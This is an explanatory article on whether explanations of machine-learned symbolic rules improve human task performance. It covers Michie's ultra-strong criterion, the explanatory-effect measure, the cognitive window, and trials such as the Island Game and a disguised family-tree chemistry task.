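# Why explanations of learned rules can fail to improve human performance

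## What does it mean for an explanation of a learned rule to help someone?

Machine learning programs improve at a task by generalising from examples. Most store what they have learned as long arrays of numbers that nobody can read. Some write it as a general procedure or definition in symbols, which translate into ordinary sentences. People can study a *learned rule* of this kind and then try the task themselves. When researchers tested this, some explanations raised people's scores, others made no difference, and a few lowered them.

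Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) ran one such experiment in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using a game they called the Island Game. Two players take turns to occupy nine territories, three on each of three islands. Every territory carries one or more resource symbols, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three instances of the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, with territories in place of squares and winning sets in place of lines. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses because many adults already play it well, so an explanation could do little to improve their play.

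Participants recruited online learned how to play the game, then tried to find the best move in each of fifteen positions. Next, they trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and then finding out which was right. The main comparison covered 58 people with middling scores on the first test. Of these, 29 trained only on the nine positions and their answers, and the other 29 also saw text and pictures that the researchers had derived from a rule a machine had learned for the game. Everyone then took a second test, without the explanations, on rotated and reflected versions of the first fifteen positions.

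Education researchers have names for the parts of this design. A *worked example* is a problem shown with its solution steps, which the learner studies instead of solving. The training positions were similar, but they gave the right move without the steps. The added text and pictures are an *instructional explanation*, which is one that a teacher, book or machine provides. A *self-explanation* is what learners tell themselves while they study ("that move was right because it threatens two lines"), and people in both groups were free to produce them. Learners do all this thinking in *working memory*, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information. A traditional estimate of its capacity is seven items, give or take two, so a rule can be easy to read but too long or complex to carry out in the head.

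### How a machine arrives at a readable rule

The Island Game rule came from *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that outputs logical rules. The learner starts with positive examples (cases where the target concept holds), usually some negative examples, and background concepts called *primitives*. It searches for rules that, together with the primitives, logically imply the positive examples but not the negative ones.

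Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate the method with the task of finding the last letter of a word. The examples pair "machine" with e, "learning" with g and "algorithm" with m. The primitives concern lists: what the first item is, what remains after its removal, and whether a list is empty. From these a system can assemble two lines:

- If nothing remains once you remove the first letter, that letter is the last letter.
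- The last letter of whatever remains is also the last letter of the whole word.

The second line takes "cat" to "at" and then to "t", where the first line gives the answer. The rule works for words of any length, including "cat", which no example mentioned.

The set of all rules that a learner could consider is its *hypothesis space*. Without restrictions it is infinite, so the designers permit only certain forms. MIPlain, the program that learned to win at noughts and crosses for the Island Game experiment, had four templates to fill. One of them reads "P holds of A and B if Q holds of A and B, and R holds of B", where the letters P, Q and R stand for primitives or for new concepts that the program defines as it goes. Its primitives were making a legal move, recognising a won board and counting a player's pairs. A pair is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. For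 positions that the first player can win in two moves, MIPlain's rule comes to this in plain words:

- Make a move that leads to a "good" board.
- A board is good if you have exactly two pairs on it and your opponent has none.

The rule is correct, but it omits the reason it works. An opponent without a pair cannot win on the next turn and can block only one of your two pairs, so you can win with the other. Readers have to work out this reason through self-explanation, or else follow the rule without understanding it. When Ai and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies in writing, they gave the top grade to answers that stated the causal connection.

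The primitives determine what a rule can describe. A related program that could make moves and recognise wins, but could not count pairs, learned a strategy that looks ahead through the opponent's replies. In the experiment, both groups heard about pairs before the training on solved positions, so any difference between them came from the explanations, not the vocabulary.

### Michie's three criteria

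Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed in 1988 that researchers should judge a learning program by more than the accuracy of its predictions. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out his criteria, each of which includes the one before:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the program also states its hypotheses in symbolic form.
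- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than a person who has studied the data alone.

Muggleton and colleagues observed that most machine learning meets only the weak criterion. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the same judgement, which it extends to AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human players of Go, but it defines the ultra-strong criterion more loosely, as the ability to teach the system's hypothesis to a human. That definition drops the comparison with studying the data. A system could therefore meet it if a class read its explanation and passed a test, even if every pupil could have passed after looking at the examples. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, keeps the comparison and draws the practical conclusion that a developer's description of a hypothesis as interpretable does not show that anyone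 can use it.

Thirty years passed before anyone documented a test of the third criterion. Comprehension was harder to measure than predictive accuracy, and by the 1990s machine learning was usually defined in terms of accuracy alone. Muggleton and colleagues adapted the reading tests that schools give to children. In these tests, a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require inference, and the proportion of right answers measures how well the pupil understood it. Muggleton and colleagues tested adults instead, and gave them logic programs to read.

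### The explanatory effect

The *explanatory effect* turns Michie's third criterion into a subtraction. One group studies solved examples. Another studies the examples with an explanation of the rule that a machine learned from them. Both then attempt new problems from the same domain, with the study material out of sight. If C stands for a group's mean score, the effect is

E = C(explained) − C(examples only)

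The explanation was beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative. If E is zero, it had no observable effect. For example, if the group given the explanation gets 80% of the new problems right and the other group gets 70%, E is ten percentage points.

Two real groups almost never have identical means, so deciding whether an explanation helped requires a statistical test. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) therefore call an explanation beneficial or harmful only when the difference is significant. The third outcome, "no observable effect", covers every gap too small for the trial to distinguish from chance, which in a small trial can be quite a large gap. Suppose each group has 29 people, as in the Island Game comparison, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference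 is then √(20²/29 + 20²/29), or about 5.3 points, and a gap has to exceed roughly 10.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A trial of that size would usually miss a true benefit of five points, so a finding of "no observable effect" would not show that the explanation had no effect.

*LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent statement of the formula and makes the conditions of a fair comparison explicit. The two groups must be separate random samples from the same population, similar in size and large enough. The score can be any measure of performance on the task, not just the percentage of right answers. A positive E is necessary for a claim of ultra-strong learning but does not establish it without the appropriate test.

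E is also specific to the combination of rule, people and examples tested. The same explanation may help beginners but have no effect on experienced players, and a mean can hide the fact that some people improved while others got worse. Calling a learned rule "comprehensible" without qualification therefore leaves out most of what a trial measures.

The standard is demanding because the comparison group also learns. *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Koedinger and colleagues, 2010) suggests that examples may help novices simply because they more quickly supply the information from which a person can induce general knowledge. Someone who has seen nine solved positions may well work out "threaten two lines at once" unaided. An explanation therefore has to convey something people would have missed, or help more of them work out the rule.

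Comparing people's scores before and after training doesn't show whether an explanation helped them. If a group given the explanation and a group trained without it both improve from 50% to 75%, the explanatory effect is zero. If the explained group had reached only 70%, the explanation would count as harmful even though its members improved, because they would have learned more without it. An explanation can therefore be harmful without misleading anyone. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a rule can do harm by being too large to learn, and that it brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly.

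The comparison group can also inflate E. If the examples are so few or so obscure that nobody can learn from them, even a clumsy explanation will produce a large E. Readers of these trials therefore need to know the examples-only group's score as well as the difference.

### Measures that resemble it

Much research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems intelligible to people, measures something other than whether an explanation improves performance, often whether people like it. Ratings are useful because they are easy to collect and because people may not read an explanation they dislike. But a reader or another program can rate an explanation without attempting any new problems, so a high rating may not mean that the explanation helps. In the 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues, explanations that had earned higher ratings gave learners no advantage over studying alone.

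Feeling that they understand an explanation also doesn't show that it helped someone. In a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, which Muggleton and colleagues review, participants ranked models by how understandable they seemed and put decision trees above sets of rules. These rankings were impressions that participants never had to act on. Ai and colleagues point out that self-reports can also be biased by how well respondents know the subject. People who know little about it are poorly placed to notice what they have failed to grasp.

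Predicting what the machine will do is a stricter test, since it has right and wrong answers. In another study from the same review, Lakkaraju and colleagues showed people classification rules in one of two formats and asked them what decisions would follow. People answered faster and more accurately with one format than with the other. But the study had no group that saw only examples, so it could not measure an explanatory effect. Predicting a model's output also differs from performing the task well whenever the model is wrong. Someone who can predict the mistakes of a faulty medical program understands the program, but would misdiagnose patients by imitating it. In the Island Game, the learned rule was correct, so anyone who knew its output also knew the best move. This is one reason small games with exact solutions suit this research.

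Finally, learning a rule can be confused with making good decisions while a machine is still giving advice. King reports a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked together with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combined performance may be what matters to a hospital that plans to keep its software running, but it is weak evidence of what the people have learned. A doctor who copies good advice will score well as long as the advice continues, and only a test without the advice would show whether the doctor has learned the rule behind it.

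## How can the mental cost of a rule be estimated?

Researchers can measure an explanatory effect only after people have studied the explanation and taken the test. To predict the result, they need to estimate from the written rule how hard people will find it. Ai and colleagues proposed the *cognitive window* for this purpose. It quantifies their two conjectures, that a rule must be small enough to learn and that applying it must take less mental effort than working the problem out directly. Each condition has its own formula, and a rule can meet one but not the other. The idea goes back to Donald Michie, who developed it while working on chess endings.

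### Michie's human window

By 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a table of about four million entries that gave the best move in every position of the chess ending with king and queen against king and rook. Chess masters with the queen can ordinarily beat any human defender in this ending. At a conference in Toronto that year, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried and failed to beat the table's defence. They wanted to know the ideas behind it, but they could get no explanation from the program or from Thompson, because the table contained only positions and moves.

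Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains that many different programs can play this ending perfectly. One extreme is the table. A person could print it like a telephone directory and look up each move, but the entries don't explain the moves. The other extreme is a short program that contains the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end. People can easily understand this program and check that it is correct, but they can't carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies. Other programs fall between these extremes. Some sort positions by features a player would recognise, and others split the ending into smaller goals and search only a little way towards each. Michie's *human window* is the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out.

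Michie wanted such programs so that experts could supervise machines. One of his examples was a rolling mill at the Hoogovens steel company, where human operators watched an automatic control system and could override it. They could not understand what the system was doing, and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

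A supervisor can consult the table of moves, but people in a trial of explanatory effect must answer without the study material, and nobody can memorise four million entries. Ai and colleagues therefore ask whether people can learn the rule, whereas Michie asked whether they could understand it. They also require that people be able to carry out the rule with less work than solving the problem directly. In their later paper on sorting, they acknowledge their debt to Michie and describe his window as a balance between storage and computation.

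### Is the rule small enough to learn?

The learning condition rests on a picture of the learner as someone searching through possible rules. A large hypothesis space makes the search long, and Ai and colleagues suppose that each group of people can manage a space only up to some size B:

B = m^n · p^((1+j)n)

- **m** is the number of templates available for writing a clause, which is one line of a rule.
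- **p** is the number of concepts that can fill the gaps in a template.
- **j** is the largest number of conditions that a clause can contain.
- **n** is the largest number of clauses of the rule that everyone in the group can comprehend.

The formula counts the ways to write a rule. For each clause, the learner picks one of m templates. Each template has one gap for the concept that the clause defines and up to j gaps for its conditions. There are p ways to fill each gap, so there are at most m · p^(1+j) possible clauses. For a rule with n clauses, the learner makes this choice n times, which gives at most (m · p^(1+j))^n ways to write the rule.

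MIPlain, the program behind the Island Game explanations, used four templates with at most two conditions each. Ai and colleagues counted two concepts: making a move and counting pairs. Each clause therefore multiplies the space by 4 · 2³, or 32.

| Clauses | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 |

The conjecture is that explaining a rule from a space larger than B will do harm, so E will be negative. Ai and colleagues reason that people who cannot take in the whole rule will learn part of it, and that following only part of a rule leads to mistakes. Someone who had never seen the rule would have kept solving the problem another way.

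To find n, Ai and colleagues examined participants' written descriptions of their strategies for positions that take three moves to win. MIPlain's rule for these positions places four conditions on the number of pairs. Few answers from participants recruited online stated more than one condition correctly, and few from students stated more than two. These two conditions appear in the second and fourth clauses of the rule, so the researchers set n at two clauses for the online group and four for the students. B is then 1,024 for the online group and about a million for the students. The rule for winning in two moves has two clauses, so it fits within both limits. The rule for winning in three moves has seven when written out in full, and its space of about 34 billion exceeds both.

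These limits are rough. Thirty people in the online group and thirteen students answered the written questions, and some may have been able to follow a strategy they could not describe. The limits also came from the same trial whose scores they were meant to explain. A trial with n fixed in advance, and with different people or a different game, would test the condition much more strictly.

The large numbers also make the formula look more precise than it is. The space for the rule and the bound for the group share the same m, p and j, so comparing them only tests whether the rule has more clauses than the group can handle. Comparing seven clauses with two or four gives the same prediction. The size of the space also depends on what is counted. Counting a concept that MIPlain defined for itself, such as a "good" board, as a third concept raises the multiplier for each clause from 32 to 4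 · 3³, or 108, and the space for four clauses from about one million to 136 million, even though the rule and the learners are the same.

It is also unclear why people would need to search a hypothesis space for a rule that somebody has just explained to them. Ai and colleagues assume that learning from an explanation is similar enough to learning from examples for the same bound to apply. This may be true for people who skim the text and reconstruct the rule from the positions beside it. For people who read carefully, the number of clauses may matter mainly because they have to remember each one.

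### Is the rule cheaper to apply?

A short rule can still take a lot of work to carry out, like the chess program that searches every line of play. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting symbols. An unknown counts as 1, and so does the answer "true" or "false". A constant, such as a number or a mark on the board, counts as 1 for each character. A statement that applies a concept to some things counts as 1 for the concept plus the count for each thing. A noughts-and-crosses board therefore counts as 10, with 1 for the concept "board" and 1 for each of its nine squares, whether the square holds X, O or nothing.

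The *cognitive cost* of a rule is the sum of these costs over everything a person has to process while carrying it out. Ai and colleagues work through a single move. X has the top-left, top-middle and centre squares, and O has the other three corners. X looks for a next position and finds one by playing in the bottom-middle square, which completes the middle column.

| Item processed | How the symbols add up | Cost |
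|---|---|---|
| The question "which board can follow this one?" | 1 for "move", 10 for the board, 1 for the unknown next board | 12 |
| The answer "this board can lead to that board" | 1 for "move", 10 for each of two boards | 21 |
| The confirmation that the answer is true | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

A cost of 34 means little until it is compared with the work people would do if nobody had explained the rule. Ai and colleagues estimate that work from the *primitive solution*, the solution that uses the fewest primitives. In noughts and crosses, it needs two primitives, making a legal move and recognising a won board, because no program can learn to win with only one of them. Ai and colleagues conjecture that E will be zero or negative if the mental cost of applying the explained rule is at least as high as that of the primitive solution.

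The primitive solution for winning in one move is to make a move that produces a won board. MIPlain learned the same instruction, so applying its rule takes the same mental effort and, on this condition, explaining it can't help. In the later trial on sorting, the rule for merging two ordered lists was also the same as the primitive solution, and Ai and colleagues again predicted no benefit.

The two solutions differ when a win takes two moves. Suppose X holds the top-left corner and the centre, O holds the top-middle and bottom-right squares, and X is thinking of playing in the bottom-left corner. Under the primitive solution, X has to imagine O playing in each of the four squares that would remain empty, check that none of these replies wins, and then find a winning answer to each. That makes at least eight imagined moves. At 21 symbols each, these moves take at least 168 symbols, not counting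 the checks on whether somebody has won.

With the concept of a pair, X needs to look at only one board. The left column would contain two Xs and an empty square, and so would the diagonal from bottom left to top right. O's two marks do not share a line. X would have two pairs and O none, so the move wins. Each count of pairs takes 13 symbols (one for the concept, ten for the board, one for the player and one for the number), so the two counts take 26. Both 168 and 26 are partial totals, but the difference between them illustrates the saving. Someone has already looked ahead and stored the result in the concept of a pair, so the player can recognise a pattern without working through the replies. By Ai and colleagues' count, MIPlain's rules have a lower mental cost than the primitive solution for wins in two moves and wins in three.

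Adding a concept raises p, which enlarges the learner's search, but it can more than offset this by shortening the rule. With four templates and two conditions per clause, a rule with four clauses and two concepts is one of about a million possible rules. If a third concept reduces the rule to two clauses, the number of possible rules falls to 108², or 11,664. A good concept can therefore make a rule easier both to learn and to apply.

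A rule that meets both conditions might still leave scores unchanged if people could have worked it out from the examples.

The primitive solution may also be a poor model of what people do unaided. Ai and colleagues note that the solution with the fewest primitives may not be the one that takes the least mental effort. Both groups in the Island Game knew about pairs, so some people in the examples-only group may have looked for pairs instead of working through every reply. An explanation would have saved these people less work than the formula implies, and perhaps none.

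### What a count of symbols leaves out

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by counting a primitive as a single step and leaving out the work inside it. The calculated cost of counting X's pairs is 13 symbols, even though a beginner may have to inspect all eight lines on the board. In the Island Game the same inspection probably takes longer, because the winning sets are scattered, but the calculated cost is the same. To help players with this, the researchers put related territories in bold whenever a player held two of a set. This can make a rule much easier to use without changing its calculated cost.

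The cost also depends on how the programmer represents the data. In the paper on sorting, Ai and colleagues represent a list that contains 1 and 0 as one pair nested inside another, at a cost of 5. The same list would cost 3 in the flat form that they use for the noughts-and-crosses board. The costs of two rules are therefore comparable only if the data in both have the same form. Even then, some of the differences look odd. The number 100 costs three times as much as 7, though few adults would find it three times as hard to keep in mind.

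A more basic problem is that the formula counts symbols because working memory is small, yet it adds up everything a person processes from start to finish. A recipe with forty easy steps could therefore have a higher cognitive cost than a single hard comparison, even if the recipe never requires remembering more than one step at a time and the comparison overloads memory. The total may be a reasonable guide to how long a task takes and how many chances there are for a slip, but the most a person must hold in memory at once would be a better guide to whether they can do the task at all.

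The formula also leaves out practice. It gives the same estimate for a person who has used a rule fifty times as for one who has just read it. But practised people group things that belong together into a *chunk*, which they hold in memory as one item. For example, an experienced player sees two open lines as a single threat. Ai and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research that chunking reduces the load on short-term memory, but their formula does not account for it. Familiar wording could matter for a similar reason. The formula counts each concept as 1 whatever its name, so a rule about "pairs" gets the same estimate as a rule about "zorps", although readers already know roughly what a pair is.

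### Boolean complexity

Psychologists have tested a simpler measure, *Boolean complexity*, on many more rules. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) examined categories that depend on yes-or-no features. A category's Boolean complexity is the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula that defines it. "Large and dark, or large and not dark" mentions features four times, but it means the same as "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or neither large nor dark" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

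Participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each imaginary species, a screen showed all the members and all the non-members together for a fixed time, such as ten seconds if one of the two groups contained two amoebas. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and judged whether each one belonged to the species. The experiments included 215 people and covered 41 logically distinct types of category.

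People made more mistakes as complexity increased. Earlier researchers had ranked six of the types by how hard people found them. The complexities of those six are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the ranking, including the near tie among the three types with a complexity of 6. Across all the categories, complexity and whether the species was the smaller or the larger group together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. People did better when the species was the smaller group. Feldman attributed the rest to strategies and processing factors that were still unknown.

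This is much firmer support than the cognitive window has, but the claim it supports covers a narrow class of rules. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) called the result important in the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it would generalise. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the approach to a wide range of categories defined on two dimensions, from regular to highly irregular, and found that the length of the shortest description again accounted well for performance. Perception also matters, however. The six well-known types follow the order that Feldman's measure predicts when adults classify objects with features that are easy to tell apart, such as size, shape and shading, but the order changes with other materials and other learners.

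Boolean complexity cannot replace cognitive cost, because it measures the category and not how someone states it. A clumsy definition and an elegant one receive the same score if they use the same features and pick out the same objects, so the score cannot help a teacher choose between two explanations of one rule. Feldman's participants also received no explanation, and they were tested on the same amoebas they had just studied. The experiments therefore show which categories people can learn quickly from examples, but not whether people can apply a rule to new cases after reading it.

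They also leave open whether people were using rules. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of concept learning assume that people store examples without summarizing them. In these theories, a person classifies a new amoeba by its resemblance to remembered ones. The review argues that people do look for simple descriptions, and Feldman's results favour that view. But if a learner relies on remembered examples instead of searching through a list of possible rules, the bound B has no clear meaning for that learner.

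### Halford's limit on related variables

The psychologist Graeme Halford proposed measuring the mental load at one moment by counting the variables that a person has to relate to each other in a single step. "This medicine lowers fever" relates two variables, the medicine and the fever. If the effect depends on the dose, there are three, and if the influence of the dose depends on the patient's age, there are four. Considering the variables one at a time does not reduce the load, because the effect of each depends on the others.

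In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. People were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four related variables at once.

This suggests that people can manage a long rule if each step relates only a few things, but may be unable to follow a one-line rule that relates many at once. Halford also allowed for chunking, in which people treat several variables as one when they don't need to consider the relations among them. A player can use the concept of a pair in roughly this way, instead of relating a move, a reply and an answer to the reply. The evidence for a limit near four is direct, but it comes from people reading graphs. The measure also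 requires someone to judge which parts of a rule people must consider together, so different analysts could reach different counts for the same logic program.

### Rule complexity in visual puzzles

The most recent evidence comes from richer problems. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave people 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which was made to test abstract reasoning in AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then draw the result for a new grid. One puzzle requires drawing a blue outline around grey tiles. A more complex one requires turning a connected group of tiles green if it contains fewer than three tiles of the same colour.

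Forty supervised participants solved an average of 89.5% of the puzzles, with up to three attempts at each. In an online experiment with 220 people, the average was 80.1%. Before the analysis, three raters had scored the complexity of each rule from 1 to 3, based on how many basic concepts it used and how much its elements interacted. In the online experiment, the ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with difficulty, accounting for about 37% of the variation in difficulty between puzzles. In the supervised experiment, rules rated 2 or 3 were also harder than rules rated 1.

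The grids in the collection ranged from 3 by 3 to 21 by 21, but the correlation between size and difficulty in the online experiment was only 0.05. The number of colours predicted difficulty no better. This is a problem for a measure that counts symbols. The method of Ai and colleagues assigns a cost of 10 to merely representing a 3-by-3 grid and 442 to representing a 21-by-21 grid. People evidently see a large grid as shapes, outlines and groups rather than tile by tile, and the difficulty lies in working out what to do with them. The measure may still work for comparing two rules for the same board, since the board adds to the cost of both. But if one rule refers to the board more often, the measure will overestimate its cost relative to the other for someone who takes in the whole board at a glance.

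Many of the mistakes were also identical. In one puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer on their first attempt, but three wrong answers together were more common. Ahn and colleagues suggest that shared biases lead people to generalise in the same wrong direction. If so, the number of possible rules matters less than which ones people consider first. A person can quickly find the right rule among a huge number of possibilities if it is one of the first to come to mind, but can miss it among only a few if another rule also seems to fit the examples.

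Over the session, participants in the online experiment started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. Every puzzle had a new rule, so these results don't show how much less effort one rule takes with repeated use. The complexity scores were also human judgements, and may partly reflect how hard each puzzle seemed to the raters. As in Feldman's experiments, participants had to discover each rule from examples, but some rules that are hard to discover are easy to follow once stated. The rule in the puzzle about small groups of tiles is probably one of these, because it fits in a sentence and following it only requires counting to three.

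## When has an explained rule helped people, and when has it harmed them?

In the early trials, people benefited most from a rule that they can follow easily but rarely discover. Muggleton and colleagues taught this rule in the first documented test of Michie's third criterion. The evidence of harm comes from the Island Game trial, where explanations seem to have improved play in some positions and worsened it in others.

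### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran their trial in December 2016 with 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück, who had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language of the machine's rules. The researchers asked the students to imagine working in a chemical laboratory and gave them 21 observations about two reactions, q1 and q2. Each observation named a starting substance and its product. For example, q2 turns "ac" into "ag", and q1 turns "ag" into "an". The students also saw ten test results, in which five pairs of substances were "exothermic" and five were not.

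An inductive logic programming system called Metagol learned four rules for identifying exothermic pairs of substances. A pair is exothermic if exactly two reactions, one after the other, turn the first substance into the second. There are four rules because each reaction can be either q1 or q2. The researchers had created the problem by relabelling a family tree, with q1 for "father of", q2 for "mother of" and "exothermic" for "grandparent of".

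The rule is hard to find because the test results leave out the substance in the middle. A student who reads that "ac" and "an" are exothermic has to search the observations for "ag" before seeing any pattern. The next exothermic pair may use the two reactions in a different order.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 students to look for the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down a rule, and only one of those rules was correct. In one wrong answer that Muggleton and colleagues reproduce, the student required q2 followed by q1, which fits only two of the five exothermic pairs. In another, the student described some ways a pair could fail to be exothermic and accepted all other pairs, including two of the five negative examples. One of these was a pair three reactions apart, and the other was a pair two reactions apart but in the wrong order.

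These students then answered seven questions about the substances, studied Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules and answered only the second set of questions. The averages below leave out the student who had found the rule.

| Group | Score out of 7 before seeing the rules | Score out of 7 after seeing the rules |
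|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules without looking for them first (21 students) | no test | 4.33 |

Muggleton and colleagues based their claim on the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, which was highly significant. But the same students took both tests, so practice on the first could explain part of the rise. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem. The students who went straight to the rules scored 4.33, which is 2.57 points (37 percentage points) more than the others scored from the examples alone. Including the omitted student, who had full marks on both tests, raises the examples-only average to 2.0 and reduces the gap to 33 percentage points, which is still far too large to attribute to chance.

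The students probably learned more from examples alone than their low score suggests. The questionnaire was modelled on an earlier one, in which five of the seven questions offered "true", "false" and "don't know". Guessing "true" or "false" on those five would get 2.5 right on average, but this group averaged less than 2. Many students must have chosen "don't know" or given up, and nine of the 22 had not tried to write a rule. Some of the gap may therefore come from students who had a hunch but did not act on it until the rules gave them confidence.

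Even so, the result illustrates a favourable case for explaining a rule. The rule is hard to see in the examples, but it can be stated in one sentence, and using it only requires looking for a link between two substances. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that a class of relational concepts is hard for people to acquire but easy to understand from an abstract explanation. They had tested only one such concept, with students who could already read the machine's notation. When they published, they were already running an experiment with problems in ordinary language, for people without a background in logic or programming.

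### Familiar names and invented concepts

The chemistry problem would have been trivial if it had been about fathers and mothers. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues had already studied how much such names matter in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* In April 2016 they gave 78 students at the same university rules for the family relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each rule defined a relation called "p", and the students answered seven questions about who stood in that relation to whom. Some students saw rules that used "father" and "mother" and a family tree with ordinary names, while others saw rules that used "q1" and "q2" and a tree with letter codes.

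The researchers also varied whether a rule used an invented concept, which the learning program defines for itself to make the rule shorter. In this case, the concept was "p1", which holds if someone is the father or mother of someone else. With p1, the rule for great-grandparents needs only three lines, rather than eight lines that each cover one combination of fathers and mothers over three generations.

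Shortening the rules with an invented concept made little difference, which suggests that length was not the main thing that made them hard. The benefit came close to significance (p = 0.09) only for great-grandparents, among students who saw letter codes and had not yet had to think of a name for the relation. For the other relations, the effect was inconsistent. The reader has to work out what the invented concept "p1" means, and this may take as much effort as reading the extra lines.

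Average scores for all four relations were higher with the familiar names "father" and "mother" than with unfamiliar ones, although the difference was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03). The symbol counts in the cognitive window don't account for how familiar a name is.

Students who correctly named the relation also scored higher on the questions. For the ancestor relation, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. This does not show that finding a name helps, because students who understand a rule can presumably both name it and apply it, and answering the questions may itself suggest the name. When Schmid and colleagues asked students to name the relation before the questions, scores did not improve overall.

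The ancestor rule was the hardest of the four. Only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly, compared with 50 for the grandparent rule. Both rules take four lines without the invented concept, but the ancestor rule is recursive. It defines an ancestor as a parent, or as a parent of an ancestor, so the reader has to apply it repeatedly. Tiredness may also have contributed, because all the students saw this rule last.

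The study had no group that learned from examples alone, so it could not measure an explanatory effect. The students also had each rule in front of them while they answered. Muggleton and colleagues modelled the chemistry trial on this study and do not mention taking the rules away. If the chemistry students could also consult the rules, their 37-point advantage shows that they could apply a rule in front of them, which is easier than remembering it.

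### Three trials that found nothing

Ai and colleagues moved from classifying things to playing a game, where a player has to consider the opponent's next move. They began with ordinary noughts and crosses, in three separate trials with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations showed no consistent effect in any of the three groups.

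Ai and colleagues gave different reasons for the adults' and the children's results. Most of the adults already played so well that they had little room to improve, so the researchers disguised the game. They thought the children had limited attention and could not cope with so much information.

The first reason is plausible, and the disguise gave them a way to test it. The second fits less well with their own theory. If an explanation that overloads people leaves them with a half-learned rule, the pupils should have done worse than classmates who saw only examples, but they didn't consistently do worse. Perhaps the pupils ignored the explanations. If so, an explanation must be good enough to hold people's attention before it can mislead them.

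### The Island Game results

In the Island Game trial, the tests before and after training each contained five positions that the player could win in one move, five in two moves and five in three. For each training position, the explained group saw boards showing how the good move led to a win and what went wrong after the bad one, with text based on MIPlain's rules. The table gives the results of the main comparison, among 58 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

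| Moves needed to win | Reported effect of the explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One | No observable effect | not significant |
| Two | Beneficial | 0.028 |
| Three | Harmful | 0.005 |

Ai and colleagues use the cognitive window to explain all three results. The rule for winning in one move is the same as the primitive solution, so hearing it saves people no work. The rule for winning in two moves is short and replaces looking ahead with counting pairs, so it meets both conditions.

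The rule for winning in three moves also saves work for someone who has learned it, but it is too long to meet the learning condition. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of the rule and acting on it.

Remembering only part of a rule can be worse than not knowing it, even in a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Suppose X holds the centre and the bottom-left corner, O holds the top-middle and top-right squares, and it is X's turn. Under the learned rule, X should make exactly two pairs and leave O with none. X should therefore take the top-left corner, which makes pairs in the left column and on the diagonal and blocks O's top row. Someone who remembers only "make two pairs" could take the bottom-right corner, which also makes two pairs but lets O complete the top row and win. A player who didn't know the rule might well have noticed O's threat.

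The three-move rule has more conditions to forget, so this kind of mistake should be more common with it. The trial did not test this directly. Ai and colleagues could have listed the moves that follow from each part of the rule and checked whether the explained group chose them unusually often. Without such a check, it is a reasonable guess that scores fell because people had half-learned the rule.

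It is also unclear which comparison the p-value of 0.005 refers to. In the results, it accompanies a statement that the two groups started level and that the explained group's performance fell after the explanations, which is a change within one group. The abstract makes the stronger claim that people given such an explanation did significantly worse than people who learned unaided. Only this comparison between groups fits the paper's definition of harm. If the examples-only group also got worse on these positions, for instance because of fatigue, the explained group's fall would not show that the explanations caused it.

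### What the players wrote

After the second test, some participants reviewed up to six of their moves and described the strategy behind each. Ai and colleagues graded each answer from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earned a 1. An answer had to be unambiguous and state every condition of the rule in the right order to earn a 3, and had to explain why the move worked to earn a 4. The researchers counted grades of 3 and 4 as high quality.

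| Group | Win in one move | Win in two moves | Win in three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, examples only (15 people) | 9 of 28 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
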